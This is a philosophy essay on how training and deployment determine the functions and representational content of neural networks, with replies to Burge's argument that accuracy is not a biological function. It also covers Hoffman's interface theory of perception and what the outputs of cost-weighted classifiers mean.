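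To test whether the function a system gets from training differs from its users' aims, we need cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. The table shows what the training view and the deployment view imply about five cases, assuming that training can give a state a definite content such as "person".

| Case and output | Training view | Deployment view |
|---|---|---|
| Growers use one number from an image encoder to detect leaf rust; it rises for a leaf with smooth orange blotches of rust | error | correct |
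| A face matcher moved to a new country reports that two strangers are the same person | error | error |
| A new copy of the pedestrian detector reports a shadow as a person | error | error |
| A chance duplicate of the detector, installed in a car, reports a shadow as a person | neither | error |
| A phone that learns from passcodes has come to unlock for its owner's sister | correct | error |

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other components to use. Suppose developers train one to fill in missing patches of holiday photographs. One of its numbers comes to rise when a picture contains small orange speckles, because this helps the network fill in gravel, freckles and tweed. Some fruit growers then notice that the number also rises for leaves with rust, a fungal disease, and connect it to an alarm without any further training. Suppose it rises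 for a rusted leaf that has smooth blotches but no speckles. On the training view, the number still has the function of indicating speckles, so it is wrong. On the deployment view, it now has the function of indicating rust, so it is right. If it rises for a healthy leaf speckled with brick dust, it is right on the training view and wrong on the deployment view.

A new use doesn't always change what a state represents. In Dretske's example, someone uses a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in the wall, but a picture of a white cow would cover it just as well. Similarly, if the growers used heat from the encoder's chip to warm their seedlings, the chip would gain a deployment function unrelated to what its numbers indicate.

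On a historical theory, the growers' use can also eventually give the encoder a new function. A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. On that view, finding rust could become the encoder's function once the growers had kept and copied it for that purpose, but not when they first used it.

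Suppose developers train a network to match faces, using pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people", nearly all from one country. It wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of strangers in that country. When a border agency in another country starts using it, the rate rises to one in fifty. If the agency compares a traveller with a thousand other people, it should now expect twenty false matches instead of one.

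Both views count these matches as errors, but they describe the cause differently. Millikan distinguishes performing a function from performing it in the Normal way, which is how earlier items performed it when their success explains why their kind survived. A unit that compares hairlines may work as it did in training, but the matcher as a whole fails because hairlines vary less in the new country. On Williams's definition of a deployment function, a unit that no longer helps tell people apart has no function there. The training view makes it easier to say what happened to that unit.

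The training view's conclusion about the whole matcher is less certain. Training never rewarded the network for telling these particular travellers apart, so one could argue that its function was only to distinguish people like those in its training photographs. The agency's purpose, however, clearly includes telling these travellers apart, regardless of who was in the photographs.

A new copy of the detector has never been trained itself. Butlin says that his claims about artificial agents concern particular implementations, not the algorithms they run, so the copy may not have learned anything. Biology suggests that it could have a function anyway. Karen Neander defines an organ's function by what earlier organs of its type did, so a young frog's eyes have their function before the frog has seen a fly.

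Animals don't usually pass what they learn to their offspring in this way, and Shea's clause about learning mentions only the system's own dispositions. Read strictly, that clause would give a function to the one detector that was trained but not to the hundred thousand copies on the road. It would also leave unclear what happens to a network's function when engineers move it to another chip halfway through training. It seems more reasonable to say that copying preserves both the weights and the explanation of why they have the values they do.

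**The chance duplicate.** In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical replica of him. The replica, called Swampman, talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a standard etiological theory his eyes have no function and his thoughts aren't about anything. Many people find this conclusion very hard to believe.

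Suppose an electrical fault happens to fill a blank chip with exactly the detector's weights. The first time the chip reports a shadow as a person, the report is neither right nor wrong on the training view. On the deployment view, it is wrong if somebody has installed the chip in a car to detect people. Before anyone finds a use for the chip, it has no function on either view.

Teleosemanticists have several replies to the original Swampman story. Neander argues that we habitually infer function from intricate organisation, and that this misleads us when the organisation is accidental. She and Millikan also compare intentional states with water. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was never possible. Papineau argues that teleosemantics describes the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman could have thoughts without refuting it. Schulte objects that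 anyone who admits this possibility can no longer claim to have reduced thoughts to the products of selection.

Shea's reply is more moderate. According to Landau and Keren, he holds that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback. By the same reasoning, the duplicate chip's states could acquire content if it kept learning, but not if its weights stayed frozen.

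Another response is to stop requiring a history. The essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure is well explained by supposing they are good at a task. Swampman and the chip belong only to the second group. If having such a structure is enough for meaning, then gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant mean that one plus one is two. The essay treats the choice between history and structure as largely up to us.

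On Bence Nanay's non-historical account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. The chip has no fitness, so we would need a substitute. The obvious one is usefulness to people, but that would make the account a version of the deployment view.

The chip is a weaker counterexample to the training view than Swampman is. Swampman is persuasive partly because he may be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Few people would say the same of the chip. They may still feel that a car with the chip makes a mistake when it brakes for a shadow, but the installer's purpose is enough to explain that feeling.

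Small accidents of this kind also happen in ordinary training, as when a weight starts at the value that training would have given it. It stays there because some images push it up and others push it down by the same amount on average. Those pushes explain why the weight still has that value at the end of training, so it can have a function on a historical theory even though its starting value was luck.

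Suppose a phone unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. If it rejects a face and the same person then enters the right passcode, it adjusts its weights so that it is more likely to accept that face next time. The manufacturer added this feature so that the phone would still recognise its owner with new glasses or a beard. But the owner's sister also knows the passcode, and after she has used it every day for several months, the phone unlocks for her face too.

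On the training view, the phone makes an error the first time it unlocks for her, but her face gradually comes to help explain why the phone has the weights it does, and accepting her becomes part of its function. On the deployment view, unlocking for her is always an error, because neither the manufacturer nor the owner ever wanted it.

Learning in use may also help to decide whether a state represents an object or a cue that goes with it. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a creature with only one way of detecting something might represent just the cue it relies on. A creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of cues for its state to represent. The phone might learn to recognise its owner by her hair, then by her glasses, then by her eyes above a scarf. Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem. One difficulty is that the common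 factor in the phone's successes is somebody entering the passcode, and that person was sometimes the sister, not the owner.

The encoder and the phone show that a system's training function and its deployment function can change independently. The growers put the encoder to a new use but left its weights as they were. When the sister changed the phone's weights, its owner still wanted the same thing from it. This doesn't establish which function determines what a state represents. Someone who thinks the growers' number now means "rust" and someone who thinks it still means "speckles" can agree about the encoder's history, how it works and what the growers want from it. Their disagreement rests on intuition, or on what they want a theory of representation to explain.

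### Breeders and teachers

People choose the training objective, the photographs and the labels. If training gives the detector a function, these choices may not be enough to make that function conventional in the way the fuel gauge's is. People have also long chosen which plants and animals reproduce and what their pupils learn, and it seems much less plausible that all the resulting functions are conventional.

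Wild wheat scatters its grain when ripe. Early farmers could more easily harvest grain that was still on the stalk, and they sowed some of what they harvested, so cultivated wheat came to hold on to its grain. The farmers wanted food, and probably none of them set out to change the stalk. Still, wheat now has tougher stalks because tougher stalks hold the grain. Similarly, the engineers wanted a detector that matched the labels, but they did not choose the leg unit.

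Sometimes breeders do choose the trait itself. Pigeon fanciers have bred birds to somersault backward in flight, which is of little use to the birds. Neander's definition, read strictly, mentions only natural selection. But somersaulting gave these pigeons' ancestors more offspring, and the fanciers were part of the environment in which it did. If every fancier lost interest tomorrow, somersaulting would still explain why the birds have whatever mechanism produces it.

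Teaching is a closer comparison, because it can produce states that are right or wrong about something. Philosophers often tell a story about trainees learning to sort newly hatched chicks by sex. A trainee guesses and an expert tells her whether she is right, until she becomes reliable without being able to say which features she is using. The hatchery chose what she should learn, and the expert supplied the labels. When she later calls a male chick female, she is wrong about the chick, and few people would say she is wrong only by the hatchery's standard.

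Butlin gives a general description that fits all these cases. A process of selection or learning can create a norm if it involves an entity with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. This description applies whether or not somebody arranged the feedback.

The detector still differs from the trainee, the pigeon and the wheat, because people supplied everything for it, including its learning procedure. Butlin observes that every real form of learning has its own function, from either natural selection or design, and he thinks this should make us more confident that learning gives rise to norms. A critic could instead conclude that learning by a designed procedure can only pass on its designers' purposes.

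The mannequin example is a weaker reply to the critic than it may seem. The engineers never wanted a detector that marked mannequins, but they did want a procedure that lowered the loss, and marking mannequins lowered it. The detector's function therefore fits what they wanted the procedure to do, even though it differs from what they wanted the detector for.

A commenter on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* calls intentionality, the property of being about something, original if no other intentionality produced it, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. We can distinguish functions in the same way. The coach's coins have neither an original nor an intrinsic function. The leg unit's function isn't original, because people's intentions helped produce it. But on the training view it is intrinsic, because reinterpreting the unit today can't change what lowered the loss last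 year. If a norm is a system's own whenever it would still hold if all interpretation stopped, an intrinsic function is enough to give a system a norm of its own.

A function arguably doesn't have to be original to be the system's own. Suppose we discovered that visitors from another planet had bred our distant ancestors for good eyesight. The function of our eyes would then not be original, but it would be strange to conclude that when we mistake a shadow for a person, we are wrong only by the visitors' standard.

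## Useful errors in animals and the gap between fitness and accuracy

Even if a system has a function of its own, that function may not be to represent accurately. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and mistaken perceptions can sometimes help. Burge regards accuracy as a natural norm of perception but concludes that it can't be a biological one. If he is right, teleosemanticists can't derive a standard of accuracy from selection, even for animals such as frogs.

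### The root mismatch

Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* that there is a "root mismatch" between misrepresenting the world and failing to perform a biological function. Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, quotes the main passages, which come down to this:

1. Biological functions are practical. A trait has them because of what it contributes to survival and reproduction.
2. Accuracy is a relation between a representation and the world, and it has no practical value in itself.
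3. So representing accurately is not a biological function.

Burge accepts that accurate perceptions usually help an animal, but he thinks they help through what they make the animal do. On his account, a state we would call a predator detector has the biological function of starting an escape, not of detecting the predator.

Burge supports the argument with an imaginary rabbit-like animal. It has a mechanism that responds to signs of danger by making it run. Most of the alarms are false, but every run makes the animal stronger and more agile, and so more likely to escape when a predator does come. When the mechanism responds and there is no predator, it misrepresents the situation. Yet Burge sees no biological failure, because the mechanism's biological function is to help the animal avoid predators, and running from a false alarm helps with that.

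### Polar bears and sperm

Graham accepts that accuracy does not in itself further fitness. He objects that Burge needs a further, unstated premise to conclude that accuracy is not a biological function. The premise is that a capacity can be a biological function only if it furthers fitness in itself. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating might pass that test, but pumping blood would not, because moving a fluid around does an animal no good unless the fluid carries oxygen to muscles that the animal uses to feed or flee. Since pumping blood is the standard example of a biological function, Graham rejects the premise.

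Graham's own example is the polar bear's white fur. Where polar bears live, the fur matches the snow and hides the bear from its prey, so the bear gets more to eat. This benefit is indirect and depends on the surroundings, since white fur would make no difference in a dark cave. But matching the snow helps explain how polar bears survive, and Graham thinks that is enough to make it a function of the fur. Accuracy can help explain survival too, since an animal walking towards a cliff does better if it sees the edge in the right place.

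Graham's answer to the rabbit example is that one mechanism can have several functions, as a tongue does in an animal that both eats and talks. The alarm may function both to exercise the animal and to represent danger, in which case a false alarm performs the first function and fails at the second. Accuracy matters to the animal because, if the alarm stayed silent when a predator arrived or put the predator in the wrong place, even an animal made very fit by exercise might run straight into the predator.

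Graham adds a parallel with sperm. If producing sperm also kept the testes healthy, every batch would improve the animal's later fertility. By Burge's reasoning, a batch that fertilised nothing would then not have failed in any biological sense, which Graham calls absurd. Sperm also show that a function need not be performed reliably. Their function is to fertilise eggs, even though almost all of them fail, because the rare successes explain why animals still make them.

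### Two functions from one episode of selection

The polar bear example doesn't refute every version of Burge's argument. The fur matches the snow, and that match affects the bear's prey, but accuracy is harder to describe as an effect. Vicente reconstructs Burge's argument around this point, using the etiological account, on which a function is an effect that selection favoured. A perceptual state can make an animal run, and the animal runs in the same way whether or not a predator is there. Selection therefore seems to act on the running, regardless of whether the state was correct. Vicente contrasts this with a chameleon's skin, which selection favoured because it matched the surface underneath.

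His reply uses Dretske's recruitment account. If selection puts a state in control of running because the state tends to occur when there is danger, it gives the state the functions of both causing running and indicating danger. Similarly, when an engineer builds a temperature sensor into a thermostat, the sensor gets the function of indicating the temperature because it is also given the function of helping to control the heating.

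The two functions can then fail separately. An animal might detect a predator correctly but freeze, so that the state indicates danger without causing flight. Burge's animal has the opposite failure, since it flees when no predator is there.

Vicente admits that, on this account, indicating danger is a biological function but not a selected effect, so we may have to revise the etiological definition. The revision seems small, because we can't explain why running at those moments kept animals alive without mentioning that predators were often there.

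He also argues that the mismatch argument would rule out a biological function that Burge accepts. Burge allows that a plant's registration of light can have the function of carrying information, but carrying information does no more for fitness in itself than accuracy does. If the argument shows that accuracy can't be a biological function, it also shows that carrying information can't be one.

Perhaps the animal's alarm is not false, because its state represents a nearby sound and there was one. Vicente doubts that this solves the problem, because the animal also runs from sudden shadows and changes of colour. If a single state explains all these reactions, it probably represents something more general, such as a sudden change in the surroundings, and the animal could still benefit from representing such a change when none had occurred.

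These replies refute the claim that accuracy can't be a biological function, but they don't show that biological function explains what accuracy is. Graham himself makes this point by imagining an animal whose ancestors gradually stopped moving, lost their predators, and came to feed like plants and reproduce without mates. The animal still sees its surroundings correctly but makes no use of what it sees. Its perceptions no longer have any biological function, yet Graham is willing to grant Burge that they are accurate.

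A teleosemanticist could insist that the animal's states lost their content along with their function, or that they kept both from a more distant past. Both answers are coherent, but neither will persuade someone who finds it obvious that the animal still sees a rock as a rock. Graham assumes that perceptual states can be accurate, then shows that accuracy helps. Burge can accept this and still hold that accuracy belongs to perception whether or not it helps.

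### Costly misses and cheap false alarms

Burge's animal benefits from false alarms because they give it exercise. Real animals often tolerate false alarms for a simpler reason: missing a predator is far more harmful than running from nothing. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named this the smoke detector principle, after a device that most people keep even though making toast can set it off.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Let *p* be the probability that it is one. Running away costs *C*<sub>R</sub> whether or not the lion exists, and we can assume that it always works. Staying put costs *C*<sub>D</sub> if there is a lion and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is *pC*<sub>D</sub>. Running is therefore better whenever

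*p* > *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>D</sub>.

If running uses 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. Suppose it hears 1,000 noises, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a lion. Running every time uses 100,000 calories. Staying every time leads to about 20 attacks, equivalent to losing 200,000 calories. The animal does better by running, although about 980 of the runs are unnecessary. If the chance were only half a per cent, staying would lead to about 5 attacks, equivalent to losing 50,000 calories, and the animal would do better to stay.

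Graham uses the same imbalance to explain why many danger detectors are effective but not reliable. They nearly always respond when danger is present, but they also often respond when it isn't. He thinks accuracy still explains why animals have them, since a detector that missed the lions would be useless even if it never gave a false alarm.

But an animal can run unnecessarily without perceiving anything falsely. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a bet that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses one dollar. Someone who knows the odds should take it, because it is worth about 99 dollars on average. She will usually lose her dollar, but she hasn't believed anything false. Similarly, an animal could correctly represent the chance of a lion as 2 per cent and run because that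 is enough to make running worthwhile.

Error management theory, which psychologists developed to explain biases in human judgement, includes the bold hypothesis that people sometimes form distorted beliefs because some errors had worse consequences than others in the past. Someone walking in a forest, for example, might be too ready to believe that a stick is a snake. Efferson and colleagues modelled choices with and without such distortions. In their models, unequal consequences strongly influenced choices in both cases. A bias in interpreting evidence could lead beliefs away from the truth, but they often still moved towards it unless the bias was strong. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they tried to activate a supposed bias towards detecting agents that aren't there, but they detected no effect on people's choices.

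An animal that overestimates danger may respond to a noise in the same way as one that estimates danger correctly but flees at a low threshold. We can tell them apart only if they also use the estimate for something else, such as deciding whether to drink at the river. Some systems use it for only one thing. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's example of cockroaches, which detect an attacking toad by the gust of wind its head produces. When one signal leads to one response, nothing may determine whether the cockroach's internal state means "toad" or "possibly a toad".

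Selection also favours accuracy when errors are more harmful. In the model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best degree of bias depends on the *difference* between the fitness lost to a false alarm and to a miss, while the best investment in telling danger from safety depends on their *sum*. If predators become deadlier, an animal should evolve to be jumpier but also better at recognising predators. Selection can therefore favour more accurate detectors even when false alarms are useful.

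### Does selection drive out accurate perception?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues have argued for the much stronger claim that selection tends to eliminate accurate perception. They compare perception to a computer's desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen helps you find and delete a file, although the file itself isn't blue or in the corner.

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the idea with simulated creatures that compete for territories. In the most relevant game, three territories each contain between 1 and 100 units of a resource. A moderate amount is best, as it might be with salt, so the payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at 50 units. Creatures meet in pairs and each chooses a territory. The more payoff a strategy earns, the more common it becomes in the next generation.

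Of the three strategies, "truth" sees the exact quantity in each territory, while the other two see only three colours. The "critical realist" divides the scale from 1 to 100 into three unbroken stretches, so its colours preserve the order of the quantities. The "interface" strategy can give the same colour to very small and very large quantities, because both have low payoffs. Using information reduces each strategy's payoff, and truth uses the most.

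A simplified version of the game shows why the interface strategy does well. It has eleven quantities, with payoffs from smallest to largest of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and a creature that sees only red and green. If the six smallest quantities look red and the rest green, red territories are worth 11 on average and green ones 9.2, so the colours barely help the creature choose. If the five middle quantities look green and the rest red, green territories are worth 17.6 on average and red ones 4.

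In the full game, critical realists died out whenever the starting population included interface creatures. Whether truth or interface creatures had the advantage depended on how many points were deducted for information. With no deduction, truth creatures scored an average of 64.46 against interface creatures, which scored 61.77 against each other. When truth creatures lost a tenth of their expected score, the figures were 58.01 and 61.38. Interface creatures gained the advantage at a deduction of about 4.3 per cent, and at smaller deductions when there were more territories or resources to track.

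Mark and colleagues claimed only that selection *can* drive true perceptions to extinction, and they listed many ways in which their simulations were unlike nature. Hoffman later claimed, in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), that accurate perceptions are never fitter than equally complex inaccurate ones that are tuned to fitness. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, supports the theory with a theorem.

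One objection is that the winning strategy may be accurate. A critic on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) points out that the simulations compare a creature that represents payoffs correctly with one that represents resources correctly, in a game designed to make payoffs and resources diverge. If green means "worth having" to the first creature, it is usually right. The simulations would then show which facts selection makes creatures represent, but not whether they represent those facts accurately.

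In a reply on Leiter Reports two weeks later, Hoffman's side said that we can evaluate perceptions as true or false without first specifying what they are about. They compared this with logic, where we can tell that "p or q, therefore p" is a fallacy without knowing what p and q mean. But that shows only that we can assess an *inference* without knowing its content. We can't tell from logic alone whether p is true, and we can't tell whether "green" is a false report until we know what it reports, so the objection stands. The simulated creatures raise the same problem as the frog and the black dot.

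Another objection is that a creature has more than one thing to do. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog that needs moderately salty pools for its eggs but finds the best larvae to eat in fresh water. Suppose the eleven quantities are levels of salt, and the payoff for larvae falls steadily from 20 in the freshest pool to 0 in the saltiest. The colours that worked well for eggs are useless for finding larvae, because red and green pools are each worth 10 on average. The colours that preserve order do much better, because red pools are worth 15 on average and green ones 4.

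Berke and colleagues ran simulations with eleven quantities and two colours, in which 1,000 creatures made 100 choices in each generation. A creature knew which task it faced, but it couldn't change how things looked to suit the task. With a single task, the most common strategy after 1,500 generations preserved order in only 8 per cent of the simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The figure rose to 12 per cent with 5 tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. The variety of tasks mattered as well as the number. When there were two tasks with very different payoffs, an order-preserving strategy won in every simulation.

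The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If pools looked different to a hungry frog and a frog about to lay eggs, each task could have its own interface. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't change with goals in this way, since equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you measure them. But they acknowledge that psychologists dispute how far goals affect what we see. They also suggest that Hoffman's theory may suit animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

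In *Visual adaptation and the purpose of perception*, Phillips and Firestone (2023) describe a similar argument by Alan Gilchrist, who compares vision to a free press. A government might gain something by distorting the news, but it would damage everything else that depends on reliable information. Likewise, a hill that looked steeper whenever you were tired might save you a hard climb, but would mislead you if you wanted to use it as a landmark or escape a flood. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) argue that Hoffman's model doesn't properly account for changes in the environment, and that when it does, creatures with at least partly accurate perception do better.

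These arguments count heavily against the claim that selection generally drives out accurate perception, but they give less support to the claim that selection produces *fully* accurate perception. In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, a strategy counts as veridical if it divides a scale into two unbroken halves, so an animal could meet this standard while knowing very little about a pool.

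### Errors that never go away

The rabbit-like animal's alarm is sometimes right, and these true alarms help explain why the animal has an alarm. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that the alarm's function is to indicate predators and that false alarms are failures. This explanation isn't available for a state that is useful but always wrong.

Colour vision may be a useful error. Some philosophers think that physical objects aren't really coloured. If they are right, seeing a ripe berry as red is always a mistake, but it still helps you pick the berry out from the leaves. Prettyman mentions this possibility in *Perceptual Precision* and cites Angela Mendelovici's work on what she calls reliable misrepresentation. Mendelovici argues that such errors are a problem for tracking theories, which explain what a state represents by what it tracks in the world. The experience of red tracks ripe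 berries, or the way their skins reflect light, so tracking theories tend to imply that the experience represents one of these and is accurate.

A defender of such a theory can accept this and conclude that berries are red. Philosophers disagree about whether berries are red, so colour can't settle the matter. Prettyman's main examples concern slopes and speeds, which almost everyone agrees are real.

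A road that climbs at 6 degrees might look like a slope of 12 degrees from the bottom and 3 degrees from the upper edge. Psychologists disagree about how much of this kind of error comes from vision and how much from judgement, but Prettyman argues that at least some of it is visual, partly because people make similar errors when they match or divide angles without giving a verbal estimate. Frank Durgin and Zhi Li have suggested that the brain exaggerates the range of angles people deal with most often because this lets it distinguish more finely between angles within that range.

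The best evidence that inaccuracy can improve discrimination comes from a 2007 experiment by Durgin and Krista Gigone. People wore a headset that showed a virtual hallway moving past them and compared its speed while walking with its speed while standing still. The hallway had to move about 50 centimetres a second faster while they walked to seem equally fast. Yet people were better at telling apart speeds close to walking speed when they were walking.

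The experimenters' explanation is that subtracting a fixed amount makes differences proportionally larger. Suppose two hallways move at 120 and 130 centimetres a second, a difference of about 8 per cent of the slower speed. If both seem 50 centimetres a second slower, they appear to move at 70 and 80, a difference of about 14 per cent. A walker who is sensitive to proportions will find the second pair of speeds easier to tell apart, and so will notice sooner if something is moving unexpectedly.

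Prettyman concludes that perception succeeds when it is precise, meaning it lets us distinguish finely between the actual properties of things, even if it represents them inaccurately. Akins had earlier made a related claim about our sense of temperature, which exaggerates changes that might harm us. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they inform us about the world as it affects us.

Precision isn't wholly separate from accuracy, though, because telling two speeds apart correctly requires being right about which is faster. A visual system that exaggerates slopes but always makes the steeper one look steeper is accurate about their order, which makes it a critical realist by Mark and colleagues' definition.

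A teleosemanticist might go further and deny that there is any error, but the hallway experiment makes this harder to maintain. If a 6-degree slope always looked the same way, we could say that this look means "6 degrees", just as a thermometer with unusual numbers can still be right if we know how to read it. In the experiment, though, if the same appearance stood for a higher speed during a walk than at rest, and the visual system took account of that, people should have judged the two hallways equal when they were, and they didn't. Their comparisons put both appearances on a single scale, and on that scale at least one appearance was wrong.

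This kind of case supports Burge better than his rabbit example does. If selection kept the distortion because it helped walkers notice small differences in speed, then a walker's visual system is doing what it was selected to do when it gets the speed wrong. Graham could say that the system also has the function of representing speed accurately, but he would need evidence that perceiving speeds accurately, and not just the differences between them, helped our ancestors while they walked. Burge doesn't need that evidence, because he doesn't think the standard of accuracy comes from selection.

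He needs a reason to say that the walker's state represents a particular speed, and here the reason is that people can compare what they see in two situations. An animal that used its sense of speed only to correct its steps while walking would give us no such comparison, so we could always reinterpret its state in a way that made it accurate.

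## Errors that pay the deployer

Biologists have to work out why an animal's alarms are so often false, whereas engineers can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept. They sometimes record that decision as two weights, one for false alarms and one for misses. Once we know the weights, we can ask whether a false alarm that suits the carmaker is a mistake by the perception module or just part of a sensible policy for the car as a whole.

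### The price of a needless stop

Suppose a carmaker reckons that driving on costs 100 units if a pedestrian is in the road, and that stopping costs 1 unit if nobody is there. Let *p* be the probability of a pedestrian, given the camera image. The expected cost of driving on is 100*p*, and the expected cost of stopping is 1 − *p*. Stopping is therefore cheaper whenever 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1/101.

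This is the smoke detector principle again, except that a justified stop carries no penalty. At *p* = 0.05 the car should stop. Over a hundred such scenes, stopping every time gives a total penalty of 95, or 1 for each needless stop, while never stopping gives 500, or 100 for each of the five necessary stops missed.

The carmaker could produce this behaviour with any of three modules:

- A *probability module* reports *p*, and the planner compares it with 1/101.
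- An *alarm module* outputs "pedestrian" whenever *p* exceeds 1/101, and the planner simply obeys.
- A *weighted module* learns from a loss that charges *w* = 100 times as much for errors on real pedestrians, and the planner stops the car if the output exceeds one half.

To find the weighted module's best output *q*, assume that the training labels are all correct. The expected loss is

*E*(*q*) = −*wp* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

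and its slope is −*wp*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The slope is zero when *wp*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, which gives

*q* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*).

The slope is negative below this value and positive above it, so this is the minimum. With *w* = 1 we get *q* = *p*, as with ordinary log loss. With *w* = 100 and *p* = 0.05, the best output is 5/5.95, or about 0.84. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for any number of classes.

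Anyone who knows *w* can undo the weighting, because rearranging the formula gives

*p* = *q*/[*q* + *w*(1 − *q*)],

which turns 0.84 back into 0.05. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) proposes a correction of this kind for scores from weighted training. Also, *q* exceeds one half exactly when *wp* exceeds 1 − *p*, which is the condition for stopping. If all three modules do their jobs perfectly, the three cars brake in the same scenes.

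| Module | Where the prices enter | Output at *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | the planner's threshold | 0.05 |
| Alarm | the module's threshold | "pedestrian" |
| Weighted | the training loss | 0.84 |

### Which module was wrong?

In each of the 95 needless stops, the probability module reported a 5 per cent chance of a pedestrian, and the absence of a pedestrian doesn't make that report false. Stopping was still a good decision given that risk. McKay and Dennett, in an article on false beliefs that might be adaptive, set aside such cases as mere "action policies", which don't require anyone to believe anything false. McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that if only behaviour is biased, error management theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

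The probability module can still be wrong in other ways, for example by being miscalibrated. A module is calibrated if a pedestrian is present in 5 per cent of the scenes it scores at 0.05, and likewise for every other score. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a decision-maker can act on calibrated predictions as if they were correct, whatever the decision. This makes calibration an attractive standard for a module with many users, since it doesn't depend on how they weigh different errors.

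But calibration is a weak standard of accuracy. If pedestrians appear in 2 per cent of scenes, a module that always outputs 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but gives the planner no information about any particular scene. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) shows that a miscalibrated predictor can serve every decision-maker at least as well as a calibrated one that is less informative. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that calibration also concerns averages. Suppose a module gives a group of scenes a score of 0.05. Half show a bus stop where the chance of a pedestrian is 0.1, and half show a painted figure on a hoarding, where the chance is zero. The score is right on average but too low for the bus stop and too high for the hoarding.

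The alarm module seems to be wrong 95 times in a hundred if its output means that a pedestrian is there. If the output means that the chance of a pedestrian is above 1 in 101, it is right every time. An engineer could turn the probability module into the alarm module by moving one line of code out of the planner. That change could create 95 misrepresentations, odd as this may seem. A weather forecaster does something similar if she thinks the chance of rain is 5 per cent and announces that it will rain. Her announcement is false on most days, even though her estimate hasn't changed.

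Other uses of the output can help us choose between the two interpretations. Suppose the car also logs each alarm, and a city council uses the log to count pedestrians. The council would count a hundred where there had been five, so it would have good reason to call the outputs false. If only the brakes use the output, there may be no fact about whether it means "pedestrian" or "worth stopping for", just as there may be none for the cockroach that responds to a gust of wind.

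The weighted module's output of 0.84 is almost seventeen times too high if it is a probability, but it is accurate as a measure of comparative risk. At *p* = 0.05, the expected loss from driving on is 5 and the expected loss from stopping is 0.95, so driving on accounts for 84 per cent of the total. The output could also be inaccurate as a measure of comparative risk. If the chance of a pedestrian were really 0.2, the right output would be 0.96, and 0.84 would understate the risk.

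Landau and Keren hold that a representation's function depends on the systems that use it as well as on its causal origin, so how the planner interprets the number may matter. Suppose the carmaker buys a second planner that takes *q* for a probability and compares it with 1/101. This planner in effect applies the penalty for misses twice, so it stops the car whenever the true probability exceeds 1 in 10,001. The car now behaves badly, but the module needn't be at fault, just as a Fahrenheit thermometer isn't wrong when someone reads it as Celsius.

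The weighted module's loss fixed its scale, just as the thermometer's maker fixed the thermometer's. That scale doesn't change when one planner misreads the output. But if engineers had trained the module and the second planner together, the module would have learned to produce numbers that worked with that planner's threshold, and on Millikan's theory those successes would help determine what the numbers meant. So the way a planner uses the numbers can determine what they mean if it helped shape them during training, but not if someone connects the wrong planner afterwards.

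### Learning and choosing

The formula for *q* gives the best possible output, which real training may not reach. Autor and colleagues tested the common assumption that people who care more about some errors should train a network with a loss that reflects this. In one experiment, they trained some networks to diagnose chest X-rays with a loss that weighted pneumonia 99 to 1. They trained others with the unweighted loss, then converted the outputs with the formula. Both groups were judged by the weighted loss.

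The networks trained without weights did better. Their average weighted loss for pneumonia was 0.749, about 7 per cent lower than the others' 0.805. In a test with small photographs that gave extra weight to cats, the loss was 27 per cent lower. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the chest conditions they did not improve on average.

Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two tasks, learning what the image shows and choosing what to output. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. With a weight of 100, the best output is 0.990 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.999 when *p* is 0.9. The network can output something close to 1 in both cases, so it gains little by learning to tell them apart. Weighting spreads very low probabilities further apart, so it doesn't always weaken the incentive to learn. But the unweighted networks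 still did better, even though pneumonia appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training X-rays.

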